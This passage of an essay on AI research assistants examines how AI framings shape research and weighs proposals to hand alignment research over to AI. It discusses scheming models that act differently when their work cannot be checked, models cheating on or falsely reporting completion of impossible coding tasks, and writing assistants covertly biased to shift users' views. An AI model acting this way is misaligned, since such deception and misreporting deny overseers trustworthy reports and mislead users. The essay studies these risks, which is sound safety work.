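This doesn't show that the outline kept the scientists from choosing a different framing. Much of the literature on the AMOC is about tipping points, and a good outline should survive editing. The final report also opens with a description of its scope that reads like instructions for writing it, including an emphasis on tipping points. If those were the assistant's instructions, that emphasis came from people. The study had no group that worked without the assistant, so we can't tell how its outline changed what the scientists wrote.

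### What the scientists said about it

After the project, all thirteen scientists answered a survey. One item asked whether the assistant's first draft had anchored their thinking and led them to consider a narrower range of evidence or perspectives. Four agreed, six were neutral, and three disagreed, one of them strongly. Buck and colleagues correctly report that a majority did not share this concern, but more scientists agreed than disagreed. The item also combines two claims, so a scientist whose thinking started from the draft but who then read widely might have chosen "neutral".

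The scientists also reported how much they trusted the AI to represent "nuanced uncertainties and conflicting evidence" accurately. Nobody trusted it completely. Four mostly trusted it and did minor checks, five trusted it somewhat and checked heavily, and four didn't trust it at all. These answers concern one of the hardest parts of the job, so they are weak evidence of how much the scientists trusted the assistant to find papers or choose headings.

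Buck and colleagues argue that the draft didn't limit the assessment because the scientists added most of the final content and greatly expanded the references. But a group can add a lot under the headings it was given without asking whether a heading is missing. The climate scientists are also among the paper's authors, alongside staff of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. People who have spent five weeks on a project and put their names to it aren't the most detached judges of whether its starting point misled them, even if they answer honestly.

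### Why a good record doesn't support a framing

"The circulation has weakened since 1950" is a conclusion, and scientists know what kind of evidence would bear on whether it is true. "Tipping points, uncertainties and impacts" is a framing. It can't be true or false, but it determines the report's question, its categories and what it leaves out. A group that adopts it will spend much of its time on whether the circulation is close to a threshold. A group that started from "How fast will the circulation weaken, and which farms and ports will that affect?" could read the same papers and write a very different report.

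The philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes a perspective as a standing tendency to notice certain features of a subject, treat some of them as explaining the others, and respond accordingly. For Camp, a frame is a phrase, image or comparison that leads someone to take up a perspective, such as "conveyor belt" for the AMOC. Someone who pictures the AMOC this way will tend to think of a single loop that speeds up or slows down as a whole, and may not ask whether its parts can change separately. Two people can agree on all the facts and still have different perspectives, because they disagree about which facts matter and which explain the rest.

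A framing can mislead people even if they make no mistakes within it. For much of the twentieth century, doctors treated stomach ulcers mainly as a problem of excess acid. Drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, but the ulcers often came back. A researcher who asked which of two drugs reduced acid more could get a correct answer every time and never learn that a bacterium causes most ulcers and that antibiotics can cure them.

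A record of correct answers gives little support for adopting an assistant's framing. Suppose the epidemiologist asks the assistant her fifty settled questions and it gets 48 right. She chose the questions, so she has learned how well it answers questions that someone else has posed. To build a similar record for framings, she would need many cases where a field had adopted one way of posing a problem and someone could say how the alternatives would have worked out. But a field may change its framing only once in a generation, and hardly anyone keeps working with the old one.

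She can still test some of what a framing implies. The assistant divided her problem into reporting delays, too little testing, regional differences and noise. If these are the main reasons reported cases differ from true infections, correcting for all four should give roughly the right answer for a past outbreak whose size is known from later blood tests. If her estimate is still 30% too low, she has good reason to think something is missing. The test won't show that the missing part is people changing their behaviour when they hear the case numbers, and she could miss the gap if two errors cancel out.

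### An example from AI safety

Suppose an alignment researcher wants to know when a language model is deceiving its users. She has an agent compare two detection methods on planted lies, which researchers have trained or instructed a model to tell so that they know which answers are false. Method A looks for signs of lying in the model's internal activity. Method B has a second model read the conversation and look for anything misleading. At the same false alarm rate, A catches 90% of the planted lies and B catches 70%.

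She could reasonably accept the conclusion that A detects planted deception better than B. If she has doubts, she can rerun both methods on 200 new lies. She would expect A to catch about 180 and B about 140, a gap that chance is very unlikely to produce.

The agent's report might then propose a year of work on better ways to read internal signals. If she adopts this plan, she accepts much more, namely that studying deception means detecting internal signals. The plan leaves out models that mislead people by choosing which true things to mention, and this may involve nothing inside the model that looks like lying. It also leaves out why training made the model deceptive, which she could study without detecting any signals.

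Suppose, for illustration, that A catches only 10% of the cases where a model misleads by selection, and B catches 50%. Let q be the share of the deception she cares about that resembles the planted lies. Then

A catches 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), and B catches 0.7q + 0.5(1 − q).

A is better only if q is above two-thirds. If q is 40%, A catches 42% of all deception and B catches 58%. The agent's result was correct, but it can't be used to estimate q, because every case in the test was a planted lie. The plan in effect assumes that q is close to 1, and it could do so without containing a false sentence.

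| | Accepting that A beats B on planted lies | Accepting that deception is a matter of internal signals |
|---|---|---|
| What could show it wrong | A rerun with new lies | Finding important deception that leaves no such signal |
| How long that takes | A day or so | Perhaps years, and only if someone looks |
| What the agent's record covers | Running comparisons like this one | Almost nothing |
| What happens if it's wrong | She uses the weaker method | She works on the wrong problem |

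### Can an assistant pass on understanding?

The researcher could ask the agent why it posed the problem this way. Whether its reasons would help her depends on whether people can gain understanding through testimony. The philosopher Alison Hills thinks they usually can't. In one of her examples, Eleanor learns from a reliable friend that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor may now know this, but she doesn't understand why, and believing the reason her friend gives wouldn't be enough. For Hills, understanding why something is so involves several abilities, such as explaining it in your own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case with slightly different facts. Hearing an explanation doesn't by itself give anyone those abilities.

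Paulina Sliwa argues, against Hills, that understanding is a kind of knowledge, which would mean that testimony can pass it on like other knowledge. Kenneth Boyd argues that testimony can provide understanding at least in easy cases. For example, a driver who hears that a bridge is closed because of ice immediately understands why, since she already knows what ice does to roads. But adopting a framing for a year of research isn't an easy case, so Boyd's point doesn't answer Hills's worry here.

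Researchers who need only a conclusion can often do without understanding the argument for it. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that runs to about 17 million lines of code in the proof assistant Lean. Independent researchers reported that the proof compiles within hours, but they expect understanding it may take years. If the formal statement is right, mathematicians can use the theorem before they understand its proof.

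A framing is different because a researcher has to apply it herself whenever she decides what to read, measure or ignore. If the epidemiologist can't say why her problem has these four parts, she won't recognise a fact that calls for a fifth. Hills's abilities are a useful test, whichever side is right about testimony. Before asking the assistant, the epidemiologist could try to say which of the four parts would change if the government began paying people to get tested. If she has no idea, she has adopted the outline without understanding it.

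### Writing assistants with opinions

An assistant's text can also change what people think without their noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to produce text arguing either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. Both the posts and the writers' answers in a later survey shifted towards the view in the assistant's suggestions. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

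Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than people who didn't. About three-quarters of participants who had the assistant's help described its suggestions as "reasonable and balanced".

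Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people arguments to read. The researchers attribute this to people in effect writing the biased views themselves, which is known to change attitudes. This can't fully explain the shift, because it also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Perhaps a suggestion about the Eighth Amendment leads someone to think about the death penalty as a constitutional question, even if she deletes the suggestion.

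These results are a reason to give little weight to the climate scientists' survey, since people influenced by a draft may not notice the influence. But the experiments differ from research in important ways. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strongly one-sided assistant to find out how large the effect could be. Their participants wrote briefly about public controversies, whereas the climate scientists spent weeks challenging the draft and reversed some of its main claims.

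*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the case of an outline. In it, 47 people wrote two pieces about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. For the analytical piece, the suggestion was a finished answer. For the creative piece, it was a list of key points with a proposed structure. The finished answer made people's writing more similar to the AI's in vocabulary, structure and tone. The list of points had a clear effect only on tone.

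Of the 23 people who received the list, 22 said they had used it, compared with 15 of the 24 who received the finished answer, so these results don't show that outlines influence people less than finished drafts. Someone can adopt every point on a list in her own words, which measures of similar wording will mostly miss. The two kinds of help also came with different tasks, so we can't tell whether the kind of help or the task made the difference. Of the 37 people who said they had used a suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and 10 mentioned wording. Fifteen of all 47 said their ideas or content would have been different without the help.

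### Do warnings help?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people about the assistant's bias either before or after they wrote, and neither warning prevented the shift. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that short warnings made language models less persuasive on political issues. Its two main experiments had 1,992 and 1,216 participants. Across all the studies the team had run, warnings reduced attitude change by about 2 points on their scale, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.4.

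One possible explanation is that arguments are easier to resist than suggestions. If a model openly argues for a view, a warning gives the writer a reason to discount its arguments, but when it finishes her sentence, there may be no argument to discount. If this is right, warnings should help less with framings than with conclusions, because an outline contains no arguments for its headings. The epidemiologist also can't learn what is missing from an outline from a warning that it may be incomplete.

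Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest a more demanding precaution. Before relying on something an AI has contributed, the researcher should stop and state the claim precisely, challenge it, identify its assumptions and alternatives, examine the evidence, and record a decision to accept, revise, reject or defer it. They have not yet tested whether this helps. The procedure suits conclusions better than framings because it begins with a claim, and an outline may not contain one. They recommend stopping at four points, such as choosing a hypothesis or turning a result into a claim, all of which come after somebody has posed the problem. But they also recommend stopping whenever an unchecked assumption supports several conclusions, and most framings are assumptions of that kind.

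### Framings a researcher would have missed

A researcher who keeps out the assistant's framing still sees the problem through a framing of her own, usually one she got from her teachers and the papers people in her field happen to read. That framing can also mislead her, as it misled the doctors who thought of ulcers as an acid problem. An assistant that has learned from the literature of many fields may frame a problem in a way that nobody in her department would.

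Some research tools are already designed to do this. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one, DiscipLink, that generates questions from the viewpoint of different fields and points out themes they share. One scientist in the climate study said the assistant had turned up papers they would not otherwise have found.

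The epidemiologist could ask the assistant how an economist, a sociologist and a laboratory manager would each pose the problem of estimating infections from reported cases. The economist's version would probably begin with why people get tested, which leads to how they respond to case numbers, a topic missing from the assistant's outline. She can benefit from this without knowing the assistant's track record, because she can consider a framing in a few minutes and drop it if it is poor. She needs good grounds for choosing a framing only when she commits a year of work to it.

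This is perhaps the strongest argument for letting assistants contribute framings, but it depends on asking for several, because a single outline gives her nothing to compare. Gautam and colleagues watched 15 researchers use AI tools early in a project and concluded that the tools' confident tone made it harder to see which outputs needed the most scrutiny. An outline shown without alternatives probably has a similar effect. But Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that a large number of alternatives can leave a researcher with no basis for choosing, so three or four are likely to be more useful than thirty.

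Adopting an AI's framing also has a drawback that no single researcher will notice. If a thousand groups ask similar assistants for an outline, they may all get roughly the same one. Each group's outline might be better than the one it would have written itself, but the field would still explore fewer ways of posing the problem. Buck and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* which found that AI tools expand scientists' impact while narrowing the focus of science as a whole.

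### Writing your own outline first

Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his. This is sensible, but experiments in which people answer first suggest that it offers limited protection. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer 32.7% of the time when the system disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The physicians in Chanda's study also answered first, and still gave up about a third of the correct answers that the assistant contradicted.

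Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so they don't show how much answering first helped. They also concern single answers, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with outlines. Researchers could easily do so by randomly assigning people to write an outline either before or after seeing the assistant's, then having independent experts count the important parts missing from each final outline.

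Until someone runs it, the best argument for writing first is that it gives the researcher something to compare. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the first catch has n₁ fish, the second has n₂, and m fish appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m.

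Suppose the epidemiologist lists six parts of her problem, the assistant lists four, and three parts appear on both lists. The estimated total is 6 × 4 / 3 = 8. Together, the lists contain seven different parts, so about one is probably still missing. If she instead reads the assistant's list first, keeps all four parts and adds two of her own, the overlap is four and the estimated total is 6 × 4 / 4 = 6. Her six-part outline then looks complete because she copied four of the parts from the assistant.

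With such small numbers, the estimate is very rough. It also assumes the two lists are independent, but the epidemiologist and the assistant learned from much the same literature. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so she should treat it as a minimum. Neither list will include parts that the whole field overlooks.

Her own outline can also anchor her. The scientists in Bao's survey preferred ideas that resembled their own, and the epidemiologist may dismiss a good heading because she didn't think of it. She should write down why she rejects any part that appears only in the assistant's outline. As with single answers, she should ask for the assistant's outline without showing it hers. In the climate study, eight of the thirteen scientists said the assistant had been too agreeable at times. When someone pressed it to consider a study with conflicting results, it could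 give that study more space than it deserved given the evidence from many others.

If each climate scientist had spent half an hour writing an outline before seeing the assistant's, it would have added about six and a half hours to the 46.5-hour project. The group could then have checked which of the assistant's 82 points none of them had thought of, and which of their own points the assistant had left out.

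## A proposal to hand alignment research over to AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an AI system that far exceeds people at almost every kind of thinking. He argued that its beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. Bostrom called this the principle of epistemic deference, which the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes as a heuristic for humanity as a whole.

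The principle resembles Zagzebski's track-record argument, and Keren's objection applies to both, because a source can be more reliable than you and still not reliable enough to believe. A separate problem for the principle is that its premise concerns what the system believes, but people would only have what the system tells them. Bostrom warned in the same book that a superintelligence need not share human values, so it might have reasons to tell people something other than what it believes.

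Some AI safety researchers expect that, well before superintelligence, people will face a similar choice about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

### What the proposal involves

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out the idea in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They use "deferring to AIs" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building better successors, handling outside dangers such as a reckless competitor, and making strategic decisions. This involves both deference and reliance, since people would believe the systems' conclusions and act on them.

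Under full deference, people trust the AI systems with everything and have no adequate protection if the systems turn out to be working against them. Under partial deference, people keep some protection or still do some of the work themselves. They can also defer on only some tasks, which Greenblatt and Stastny think will probably matter well before full deference does.

Greenblatt and Stastny think full deference may become necessary because human checking is slow. AI systems about as able as top human experts might work more than 30 times faster than people. A company whose staff checked everything would fall behind one that didn't, and its staff would eventually be unable to follow the work anyway. If there is no way to get more time, they think handing over in a rush is probably the best strategy left, though they don't argue for this in the post. They would hand over to systems only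 slightly above the minimum ability needed, because they expect more capable ones to be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme, meaning to pursue a goal covertly and strategically.

The proposal requires that the systems not be scheming and that they have good judgment on questions where feedback is poor or absent. They must also be competent at messy conceptual work that nobody can check, such as choosing an overall strategy for AI risk, and must really try to do it well. As a rough target, the result should be as acceptable as if a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers had done the work. The systems would have to stay that good while thousands or hundreds of thousands of copies worked for months at perhaps 50 times human speed.

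Greenblatt and Stastny don't require the first systems to be perfect, because they hope that each generation will improve the alignment and judgment of the next. They call the range of starting points from which this would work the "Basin of Good Deference". If each handover had a 5% chance of going badly wrong, ten in a row would all succeed about 60% of the time. That would rise to about 90% if each generation halved the risk for the next. Greenblatt and Stastny feel fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but say it is unclear how it works or how hard it would be to reach.

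They mostly assume that someone has dealt with scheming separately, and that the systems don't behave differently when they recognise a test. This sets aside a large part of the problem, since they think scheming would account for most of the remaining risk at a careful developer with months to spare. They write that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks", and they would much prefer more time. They also think it unlikely that anyone will have good reason to be very confident that deference would go well.

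Their case for handing over therefore depends on the alternatives. If a company has a 50% chance of a good outcome by handing over and a 40% chance otherwise, it should hand over. They think that with very little time left, this could make sense even with systems that are probably scheming. This argument supports relying on the systems as the better of two bad options, but it gives no reason to believe them when they report that the next model is safe.

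### Clymer's version

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* (2025), the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer had earlier proposed a way for people to come to trust an AI's conclusions on questions they can't answer themselves. He would train agents to seek the truth on questions where people can judge the quality of the reasoning. Graders would check whether an agent changes its view sensibly in response to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. To avoid rewarding agreement, they would stay away from topics on which they have strong opinions. For example, he would ask how student loan policies affect university enrolment, but not whether guns should be legal.

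The developers would then test the agents on questions whose answers people know but the agents haven't seen. They might exclude everything written after 2020 from the training data, then check whether the agents forecast events better than people can and rediscover key results in major fields. To decide a question such as whether to release a new model, the developers would have several slightly different agents research and debate it, and would take the combined answer. Clymer thinks they should defer if this process reaches better conclusions than people otherwise would.

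Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who don't place the stone on the target but can keep it sliding in the right direction. The agents must start out broadly honest, and he says the plan clearly fails if they are only pretending to be aligned.

Rediscovery is a better test in some fields than in others. Physicists can be confident that their field's main results from the 2010s are right. But the alignment literature of 2020 to 2025 probably contains undiscovered mistakes, so an agent that reproduced it would partly be showing that it thinks like the field.

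### From tasks people can check to tasks they can't

Both proposals depend on the same inference:

1. The AI does well on tasks that people can check.
2. The tasks that people can't check are relevantly similar.
3. So the AI will do well on the tasks that people can't check.

Let a be its success rate on checkable tasks, s the probability that the uncheckable tasks are similar enough for that record to carry over, and b its success rate on them if they aren't. The chance that it does well on an uncheckable task is then

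sa + (1 − s)b.

If a is 95%, s is 60% and b is 20%, the chance is 65%. Raising a to 99% brings it to only 67%, while raising s to 80% brings it to 80%. So once an AI has a good record, more successes of the same kind add little compared with evidence about the second premise. There are at least three reasons to doubt that premise.

**The training signal.** Training can reward right answers on tasks that can be checked, but on other tasks it can only reward answers that look right to the people judging them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that the errors that survive such training will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. In the illustration below, reviewers catch 80% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and training removes the errors they catch.

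| Errors in 100 reports | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 10 | 2 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 9 |
| Errors reviewers find | 9 | 2.5 |
| Errors reviewers miss | 11 | 8.5 |

The reports do get better, but reviewers find 72% fewer errors and miss only 23% fewer, so they will think the work has improved much more than it has. The developer's interests can also distort the signal. Greenblatt and Stastny note that an AI with a good understanding of the situation might tell a company that it has been reckless, and that the company would have an incentive to train the AI not to say so.

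Writing an experiment and judging what it shows about a future model take different abilities. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) stresses the task of combining many results into one estimate of whether a model is safe. Suppose a safe model would certainly pass each of five tests, and an unsafe one would pass each with a probability of 30%. Starting from even odds, five passes raise the probability that the model is safe to 99.8% if the tests are independent. If there is a 10% chance that all five rest on the same mistaken assumption, and that an unsafe model would therefore pass them all, the probability is only about 91%. More tests with the same assumption would barely raise it. An agent that ran every test correctly could still be far too confident that the model is safe if it treated the tests as independent.

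Clymer replies that an AI's abilities must somehow carry over to hard tasks before it can be catastrophically dangerous. But an AI could become dangerous through skills with fast feedback, such as making models more capable, while remaining poor at conceptual work. Greenblatt and Stastny take this possibility seriously because they think companies have little commercial reason to develop good judgment in their AIs in areas where customers can't tell good work from bad.

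An AI system that recognises which of its work people can check might behave differently on the rest. If a scheming agent would also have passed a test, passing it is no evidence of honesty, just as in Goldman's example a disciple who agrees with whatever his guru says adds no evidence that the guru is right. Someone who gave scheming a 5% chance before a thousand such tests should still give it 5% after the system passes them all. The tests can expose an agent that is merely unreliable, because it will fail some of them, but evidence against scheming has to come from somewhere else.

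Deceptive behaviour is therefore an undercutting defeater, like the red lamp that shines on the widgets, because it means the agent's record no longer supports its next uncheckable claim. It doesn't undermine a proof that Lean's kernel has accepted. The mere possibility of deception isn't a defeater, since human experts can lie too. A researcher would have a defeater if she found that this agent, or another from the same training process, had misreported its work when it seemed unlikely that anyone would notice.

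There is some evidence of this kind, though not of scheming. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and a model can behave this way without a long-term hidden goal. But these failures seem to get worse as tasks get harder, so an agent that is honest on easy work may be less honest on the harder work people most want to hand over.

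### Would people recognise good conceptual work?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two alignment researchers, have objected to plans like Clymer's, and Clymer sums up their worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want an AI to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so if they train the AI by grading its work, it will learn to repeat their mistaken views. Clymer grants that grading research is easier than producing it, but perhaps not by much. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated how suddenly AI would advance, and many well-informed readers couldn't tell who was right. Graders might have the same trouble judging an AI's arguments.

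A critic in the comments on Clymer's post explains that "slop" in this debate means work that is subtly bad and hard to distinguish from good work. The critic says that finding and fixing language models' mistakes in mathematics and unusual algorithms can take longer than doing the work from scratch. Clymer answers that agents sincerely looking for such mistakes will find them to the extent that people can. That may be so, but it assumes the agents are sincere, which the graders were supposed to establish.

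Clymer's better answer is that graders should judge how an agent reasons rather than whether they like its conclusion. This works for forecasting, where people can learn which habits of reasoning lead to accurate predictions. It's less clear that it works for a question like "Is this the right definition of deception?", because nobody has a record of which habits lead to good definitions.

The critics' argument would also count against human research. Funders and laboratory heads already decide whose conceptual work to trust, often without being able to verify it. Greenblatt and Stastny name four prominent people in the field who disagree with one another a great deal, and say that the judgment of any of them would probably be good enough. They think poorer judgment within that range might make the work several times slower without ruining it.

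Still, people have a lifetime's experience of how other people go wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same mistakes. So the critics are right that graders' approval is weak evidence about conceptual work, and weaker for AI than for people. Better evidence has to come from tests in which someone eventually learns the answer.

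### Tests with delayed or expensive answers

A task that people can't check today may be checkable in a year, or by experts who spend a year on it. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest several tests of this kind.

| Test | How people would learn the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Work in a mature field such as string theory, with later results kept out of training | Experts already know the results | The field may need different skills, and later results are hard to keep out |
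| Questions from unpublished conceptual research, such as that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | The original researchers compare answers | There is little of it, and it may be wrong |
| Forecasts by an AI that has had no direct training in forecasting | Events settle them | Conceptual questions have no settlement date |
| A long trial project | Experts review it in full | Review may take as long as the project |

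These tests address the second premise directly, since each uses a task that is similar in some way to the tasks we can't check. The forecasting test is clever because the AI has to work out for itself how to get good at something, as it would in a new area of research.

The last row shows what Greenblatt and Stastny consider the main difficulty. In some areas, people would need years, or at least many months, to check a project that would take them several years to do. They point out that length alone need not be a barrier, because if the systems would have months to work after a handover, a trial a fifth as long could cover work that would take many people several years. But developers could review only a few such trials. If experts reviewed three projects and found no serious fault, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than 63% of such projects are faulty. After ten projects with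 no serious fault, the limit would still be 26%.

They also suggest measuring how much the quality of the AI's work depends on the quality of its graders. Developers could train one version with novice graders, another with competent graders and a third with experts, then have the experts judge all three on the same new tasks. If the version trained by novices does almost as well as the others, its good work can't come only from pleasing its graders, and the developers could hope that an AI trained by experts would do well on tasks beyond the experts. If quality falls steadily as the graders get worse, they should expect problems on those tasks.

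This seems the most informative test of the second premise, and people can run it now on weaker models. But novices and experts may share a mistake, in which case all three versions will share it too and the test will miss it. The test also doesn't help with a scheming agent, which could do well at every level.

### Deferring one task at a time

People could instead keep the uncheckable tasks for themselves and hand over the rest, but this limits how much faster the work can go. If people still do a share u of the work and AI does everything else instantly, the whole can go at most 1/u times as fast. Keeping a fifth of the work allows a speed-up of at most 5 times, and to go 50 times as fast, people could keep only 2%.

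A commenter on Clymer's post thinks that AI systems able to do week-long machine-learning tasks could speed up safety work 5 to 10 times, even without having interesting ideas. A critic replies that, given the time people spend communicating with the agents, this speedup would require such tasks to make up more than 90% of the work. The critic adds that real progress depends on a person developing a deep understanding of intelligence. The disagreement is mostly about what alignment research consists of, so more evidence about AI abilities won't settle it.

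The division is also imprecise. Bowkis and colleagues note that even a routine task such as searching a model for bad behaviour involves deciding which behaviours to look for and how to present the results. Anthropic's automated researchers did well on tasks where people had already made many such decisions. Someone who defers task by task therefore has to identify the judgments within each task and keep making them, including how to pose the problem.

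Deferring by task is much easier to justify than full deference. People can decide how much to trust the AI based on its record, and they can still notice if one task goes wrong. The main argument for full deference is that there may be no time for anything else. People who accept that argument should still require outside support for what the AI says about its own reliability.

### What one alignment researcher can take from this

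The argument that time is short applies to a company in a race, but a researcher deciding whether to believe an assistant's view of what deception is can usually leave the question open for a month. She may still act on the view in the meantime, for example by running a small experiment that assumes it.

She can run a small version of the test with unpublished research. Most researchers have abandoned projects after taking months to find the flaw. She can describe the starting ideas of several such projects to the assistant, along with some ideas that worked, and see whether it can tell which were flawed without knowing the outcomes. The write-ups must not be online or in any files the assistant can open. Six or eight projects won't prove much, but they cover the kind of conceptual question she works on, which few benchmarks do.

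*Tools for deferring gracefully* has advice for when the researcher does defer. It says one sign of deference is that she can't easily bring to mind the arguments for a view, or what would change her mind about it. It recommends that she say openly that she is deferring, and that she keep her own conclusions, including the probability she gave before hearing others' opinions, separate from what she took from them. It also recommends treating the source as a steward of her judgment, so that she can withdraw her trust at any time.

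It helps a researcher to write down in advance what would make her stop trusting an assistant's answer. She might write, "The assistant says this benchmark measures deception. I haven't checked. I'll drop the claim if a colleague shows that a model can score well by being cautious, or if the assistant changes its answer in a fresh session." She should also record which model she asked, so that anyone who combines her group's results can see which ones rely on the same model's opinion.
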